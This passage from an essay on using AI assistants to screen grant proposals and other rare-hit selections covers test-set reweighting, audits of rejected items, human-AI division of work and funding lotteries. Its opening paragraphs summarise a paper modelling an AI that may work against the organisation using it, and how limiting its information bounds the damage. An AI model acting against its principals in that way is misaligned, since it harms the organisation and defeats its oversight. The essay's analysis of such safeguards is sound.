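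Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that may be working against the organisation using it. The organisation knows how often an action succeeds in each group of cases, and weighs the best outcome against the worst. It should rely on the AI first in groups where the success rate is close to the threshold for acting, because there the rate gives little guidance on whether to act. If success gains 1 and failure loses 1, the threshold is 50%. If success instead gains a net 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A field where 1% of projects succeed is then a better place to start than one where 0.1% do. The paper does not work out the order for groups with success rates between such a low threshold and 50%, where many grant programmes would fall.

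Restricting what the AI can see improves the trade-off between possible gain and possible loss. Capping how many cases it may approve does not, because each unit of possible gain still comes with a unit of possible loss. Suppose 4/9 of cases would succeed. If the AI has unrestricted information and approves 4/9 of cases, the organisation could gain or lose 4/9. Now suppose the AI can identify cases that are certain to succeed, but can't identify any with less than a one in three chance of success. If it approves 1/6 of cases, the organisation could gain 1/6 but lose only 1/18. Real data seldom allow such a clean separation, and this worst case is too pessimistic for an organisation worried only about honest mistakes. The model also leaves out the heavy tail, because it gives every success the same value.

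### A testing procedure

These models all require an organisation to know where an assistant goes wrong and what its mistakes cost. The following procedure estimates both.

The tester first calculates what share of the total value the top 1% and top 10% of past items hold, to measure how concentrated value is. The tester then repeats the calculation without the most valuable item to see how much the result depends on it. In the running example, the top ten proposals hold 68% of the value, or 50% of what remains if the proposal worth 100 is left out. If the top 10% hold little more than 10% of the value, accuracy is a good enough measure and the tester can stop here.

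The next step is to build a test set with extra known hits. Suppose an archive of 10,000 proposals contains 100 hits, and the tester takes all 100 and a random 400 of the other 9,900. To estimate results for the whole archive, the tester counts each hit once and each of the 400 other proposals 24.75 times (9,900 / 400). *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) used this kind of reweighting in a study of matching patients to clinical trials. Its audit drew about a quarter of its cases from each of four groups, although one group made up 82% of all cases and another made up 4%.

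If an assistant accepts 80 of the hits and 40 of the other proposals, its results are:

| Measure | In the test set | Reweighted to the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 67% | 7.5% |
| Hits missed | 20% | 20% |

The tester reports the hits missed and the value captured alongside accuracy, because rejecting every proposal would be 99% accurate here. Each figure is reported with its uncertainty, since missing 20 of 100 hits is consistent with a true miss rate of 13% to 29%. Reading the 20 missed proposals may also show what they have in common. But a tester who changes the prompt or the cutoff after reading them needs new cases for the next test.

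Finally, the people who now make these decisions should judge the same items. Suppose they find 75 of the 100 hits and the assistant finds 80, with 65 in common. The assistant finds 15 hits that people miss, and people find 10 that it misses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together they find 90, so using both may be better than choosing one.

This comparison is unfair if people accepted all the known hits, because the human process then automatically gets a perfect score. The tester needs hits that succeeded after a rejection, such as startups that one investor turned down and another backed. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, collected such data from 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected, and found later citation records for about 70% of them.

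The human standard may be low. Wang cites a study of 6,873 grants from one US institute, in which review scores were barely better than chance at distinguishing the grants that led to a top-10% paper from the rest (AUC 0.52). In an Australian study, 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected by a different set of reviewers.

### Auditing the rejects

A test on past cases can't guarantee that an assistant will do well on new ones, so an organisation also needs to check what the assistant rejects. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that data on accepted items can't show whether hits were rejected, because the data would look the same even if every rejected item were a hit.

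Small audits are weak. If 0.5% of rejects are hits, a random 100 will include at least one only 39% of the time. To rule out m or more missed hits among N rejects with 95% confidence, an audit that finds none must cover about

N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)) ≈ 3N / m

items. With 10,000 rejects, that is 582 items to rule out 50 missed hits and 2,589 to rule out ten. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no cleverer way of choosing items can do fundamentally better in general. Even a clean audit may not be reassuring. If the assistant accepted 50 hits and an audit of 582 rejects found none, it could still have missed 49, or almost half of the total.

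An auditor who has some idea where the missed hits are can do better. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 rejects are unusual or disputed, and these contain 40 of the 50 missed hits. An audit of 80 unusual rejects and 20 ordinary ones has a 96% chance of finding at least one. To estimate the total, the auditor weights each hit by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated missed hits = Σ 1 / (chance that the audit would include the item), summed over the hits found.

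Each unusual hit then counts as 12.5 hits in the estimate, and each ordinary one counts as 450. Three unusual hits would give an estimate of 37.5, but a single ordinary hit would raise it to 487.5. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns of this instability when some items have a small chance of selection. Auditing 90 ordinary rejects instead of 20 would reduce the weight of each ordinary hit to 100.

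*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies report about AI, used such a design. Its audit covered 200 of the 447 rejected passages that had at least one positive vote from a model, but only 350 of the 22,703 that had none. Estimates can still be imprecise. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research papers, a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded records and restored seven. The weighted miss rate was 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 8.4%, which implies between three and 39 missed papers among the 469 records that nobody reread.

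These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every hit they examine. This is roughly true when the auditor checks whether a paper fits a review's criteria, and a laboratory can test a rejected compound directly. But someone who rereads a rejected grant proposal gives only another opinion, and an auditor who recognises half of the hits they examine will find half as many as calculated.

The surest way to learn the value of rejected projects is to fund some. When a US stimulus law temporarily increased research budgets, the institute in Wang's example funded 165 grants that had scored below its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above it. This suggests that the cutoff did not separate good projects from bad ones very well, but it doesn't show how projects far below the cutoff would have performed or how well the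 cutoff identified rare hits. Auditing rejections by funding a random sample is expensive. At £50,000 each, 100 grants would cost £5 million and, if 0.5% of rejects are hits, would again have a 39% chance of including at least one.

### Three ways to divide the work

One option is to let an assistant reject only the clearly weak candidates, as at the "la Caixa" Foundation. Suppose 1,000 proposals include ten hits, and human readers would recognise three quarters of them. Under the normal model used earlier for grants, an assistant whose scores have a correlation of 0.26 with merit would lose about 0.4 hits by rejecting the lowest sixth, and would save human readers from reading 167 proposals.

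The same assistant could instead nominate extra candidates and reject none. If people reread the 50 rejected proposals that it rated highest, these would include about 0.4 of the 2.5 hits that people had missed. With a correlation of 0.6, they would include 1.2. Nominating takes reading time, but it can't lose a hit that people would have funded, provided the budget grows to cover the additions. The assistant could also do both. If second readers are as perceptive as first readers, rejecting the lowest sixth and using 50 of the saved readings for nominations would find about as many hits as before with 117 fewer readings. All of this assumes that the assistant doesn't systematically underrate hits, so its rejections still need an audit.

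Evidence on a human version of nomination is discouraging. Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to rescue one proposal that the panel would reject. Wang used the conference data to simulate rescuing papers that had one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. They did about as well as papers picked at random, while the rejects with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations. An AI's nominations should therefore have to beat the highest-scoring rejects, not just random picks. However, a citation percentile is itself an average-case measure, because even the most influential paper in the field can't score above 100. Wang accepts that the result doesn't settle what happens in the extreme tail.

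The remaining option is to let the assistant decide the cases it is confident about and defer the rest to people. This works only if the assistant is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes a literature search in which people checked every paper that a language model had rejected with low confidence. The researchers then had the model rescreen the papers it had rejected more confidently, and audited 150 of the 2,343 it rejected again. Twelve of the 150 belonged in the review, so the model's confidence was not a sufficient guide to which rejections people needed to check.

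### How people and AI do together

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision protects less than it seems to. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes its authors' own study, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assessed past intensive care patients. They distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A drop of more than 100% means they were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

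The nurses had handled many of these cases easily without AI, but they did not reliably notice when a prediction was wrong. Showing them the data relevant to the patient's condition made little difference. The researchers therefore recommend testing people and AI together, and reporting results separately for cases where the AI performs well, moderately or badly.

One way to protect human judgment is to collect it before anyone sees the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks any tie, using ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People given advice were too stubborn. When the AI disagreed with them and was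 right, they changed their minds only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

But the rule beat advice only in cases where the AI was right, by 10.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, the rule did worse than advice by 11.9 points. The rule still did better on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. If these differences were the same for valuable cases, the rule would capture less value than advice whenever the cases the AI got wrong held more than about 47% of the total value. An organisation looking for hits might do better to give a second reading to anything that either the person or the AI would accept, instead of letting a majority decide.

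### Costs, weak judges and lotteries

All this checking takes time that funders are trying to save. UK Research and Innovation has committed to sharply reducing grant processing times by 2031, according to Salmon. Berger and colleagues' rule requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so it uses more human time than a single reader would. An audit of 582 rejects in 10,000 takes less time, but funders have to repeat it as the assistant and the applicants change.

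A stronger objection is that human panels also reject many hits, and hardly anyone audits them. If reviewers barely beat chance at recognising exceptional work, using them to check an AI may add expense without finding more hits. In one of Berger and colleagues' tasks, detecting deceptive hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time, and the tiebreaking rule did worse than AI advice with explanations in some comparisons. The fair response is to audit human rejections in the same way. There is still a reason to be stricter with an AI, because a single model has the same blind spot for every applicant, while a proposal that one panel dislikes may appeal to another.

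When neither people nor AI can tell which proposals are better, a funder can hold a partial lottery among those that pass a first review. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have used this approach, but points out that a lottery can fund a proposal over a clearly better one. The Swiss National Science Foundation limits this problem by drawing lots only among proposals whose range of plausible ranks straddles the funding line.

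Lotteries may also change who applies. After the British Academy introduced one, applications rose by about 70% and the share from people of Asian descent rose from 13% to 19%, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *Nature*. A German foundation cut the estimated cost of reviewing by about 68% by drawing lots before review to decide who may submit a full application. But more applications mean more first-stage screening, so a lottery after review doesn't necessarily save time.

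A lottery gives up any useful information in the scores. In Wang's data, choosing rejected papers by their average score beat a random draw by 6.6 percentile points, though that draw included weak papers that a partial lottery would have removed. But a lottery can't systematically undervalue one kind of proposal. If 300 eligible proposals include ten hits and the funder can afford 60, a draw will fund two hits on average and miss all ten about 10% of the time. An assistant that undervalues proposals like those ten could miss all of them every year.
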